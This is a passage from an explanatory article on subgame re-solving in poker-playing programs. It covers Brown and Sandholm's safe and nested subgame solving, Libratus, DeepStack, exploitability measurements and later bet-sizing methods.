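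*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that only the first player can see. She can sell it, which earns her $0.50 for heads and costs her $0.50 for tails, or she can let the second player guess. She loses $1 if he guesses right and gains $1 if he guesses wrong. If he always guesses heads, she sells heads and lets him guess on tails, for an average gain of $0.75. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which reduces her average gain to zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, although the guessing game is the same.

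Their method for poker takes account of such alternatives:

1. When the opponent makes an unprepared bet, the program sets up the rest of the hand with that bet and the correct pot.
2. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimates from its prepared strategy how much the opponent could have earned with the best prepared action.
3. It solves the rest of the hand, while allowing the imaginary opponent to take that amount instead of playing on. This pushes the program towards an answer that makes the unusual bet no more profitable than a prepared one.
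4. It repeats the process if the opponent makes another unprepared bet.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on a shortened form of hold'em, small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly. The opponent could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the program had not prepared for 0.75, as in the example above. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb with the pseudo-harmonic rule and between 119 and 150 mbb, roughly a tenth as much, with different versions of re-solving. The comparison covers only one missing bet size in a small game, but it isolates the effect well because the program distinguished every hand in both cases.

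### Libratus and DeepStack

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built, used re-solving in January 2017 against four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 120,000 hands.

In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that Libratus usually re-solved only from the third betting round onward. Earlier in a hand, too much of the game remained to solve in time, so Libratus matched unusual bets to nearby sizes it had prepared for. It had prepared for many sizes in those rounds, which kept the errors small.

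The professionals could still look for gaps in Libratus's prepared strategy for the first two rounds. Each night, Libratus selected first-round bet sizes they had used often that were far from any prepared size. It calculated answers to those bets and added the ones that were ready by morning. Crafty adjusted its opening book based on whether it had won or lost, but Libratus solved the missing part of the game, so the new answers were meant to work against any opponent.

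The victory doesn't show how much Libratus gained from its responses to unusual bets, because re-solving also let it distinguish hands that its prepared strategy grouped together. Against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, Libratus won by 59 mbb when it re-solved using only that program's bet sizes and by 63 mbb with its full method, each with a margin of error of 28 mbb. Most of the benefit against this opponent must have come from something other than extra bet sizes, but Baby Tartanian8 was not trying to exploit extra bet sizes.

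DeepStack, a program developed at around the same time, re-solves before every action, starting from the real pot. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) made this practical by stopping the calculation early and using a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand from there. They trained the network on millions of poker situations with random pots and cards, rather than only on those that good play would reach.

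Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack has no serious weakness, because the method can miss weaknesses. When local best response used only the bets that Lisý and Bowling's program had prepared for, it lost 536 mbb to that program, although an ideal opponent using the same bets would have won 90.

### What programs do now

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls programs that rely on a simplified game mostly obsolete. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), solving during play has been the main approach since 2016, and newer systems approach unexploitable play with less computation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) made re-solving practical from the start of a hand, so a program no longer has to match early bets to prepared ones. Its program ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory.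 However, *KrwEmd* (2025) reports that later programs based on deep learning had not surpassed Libratus.

Even a new calculation includes only a few future bet sizes. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) lists the sizes Libratus considered for the opponent's first bet in the last round: 0.35, 0.65 and 1 times the pot, plus all-in. If the opponent then bets half the pot, the program can solve again with that bet included, but it chose its previous move without considering that bet. *RL-CFR* (2024) instead learns which sizes to consider in each situation. In one of its examples, considering the smallest legal bet instead of a standard set of sizes gained 42 mbb.

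Matching a bet to the nearest prepared one gives an opponent an error to exploit, and the experiments show that a new calculation can remove much of it where there is time. The new answer still depends on the estimates that go into it. Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors are smaller than ε and the program repeats its solving step T times, its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

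where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More calculation reduces only the second term. The guarantee also assumes that the program considers every legal bet, which DeepStack does not do in practice. KataGo's network limited its search in a similar way when it misjudged rings in Go.
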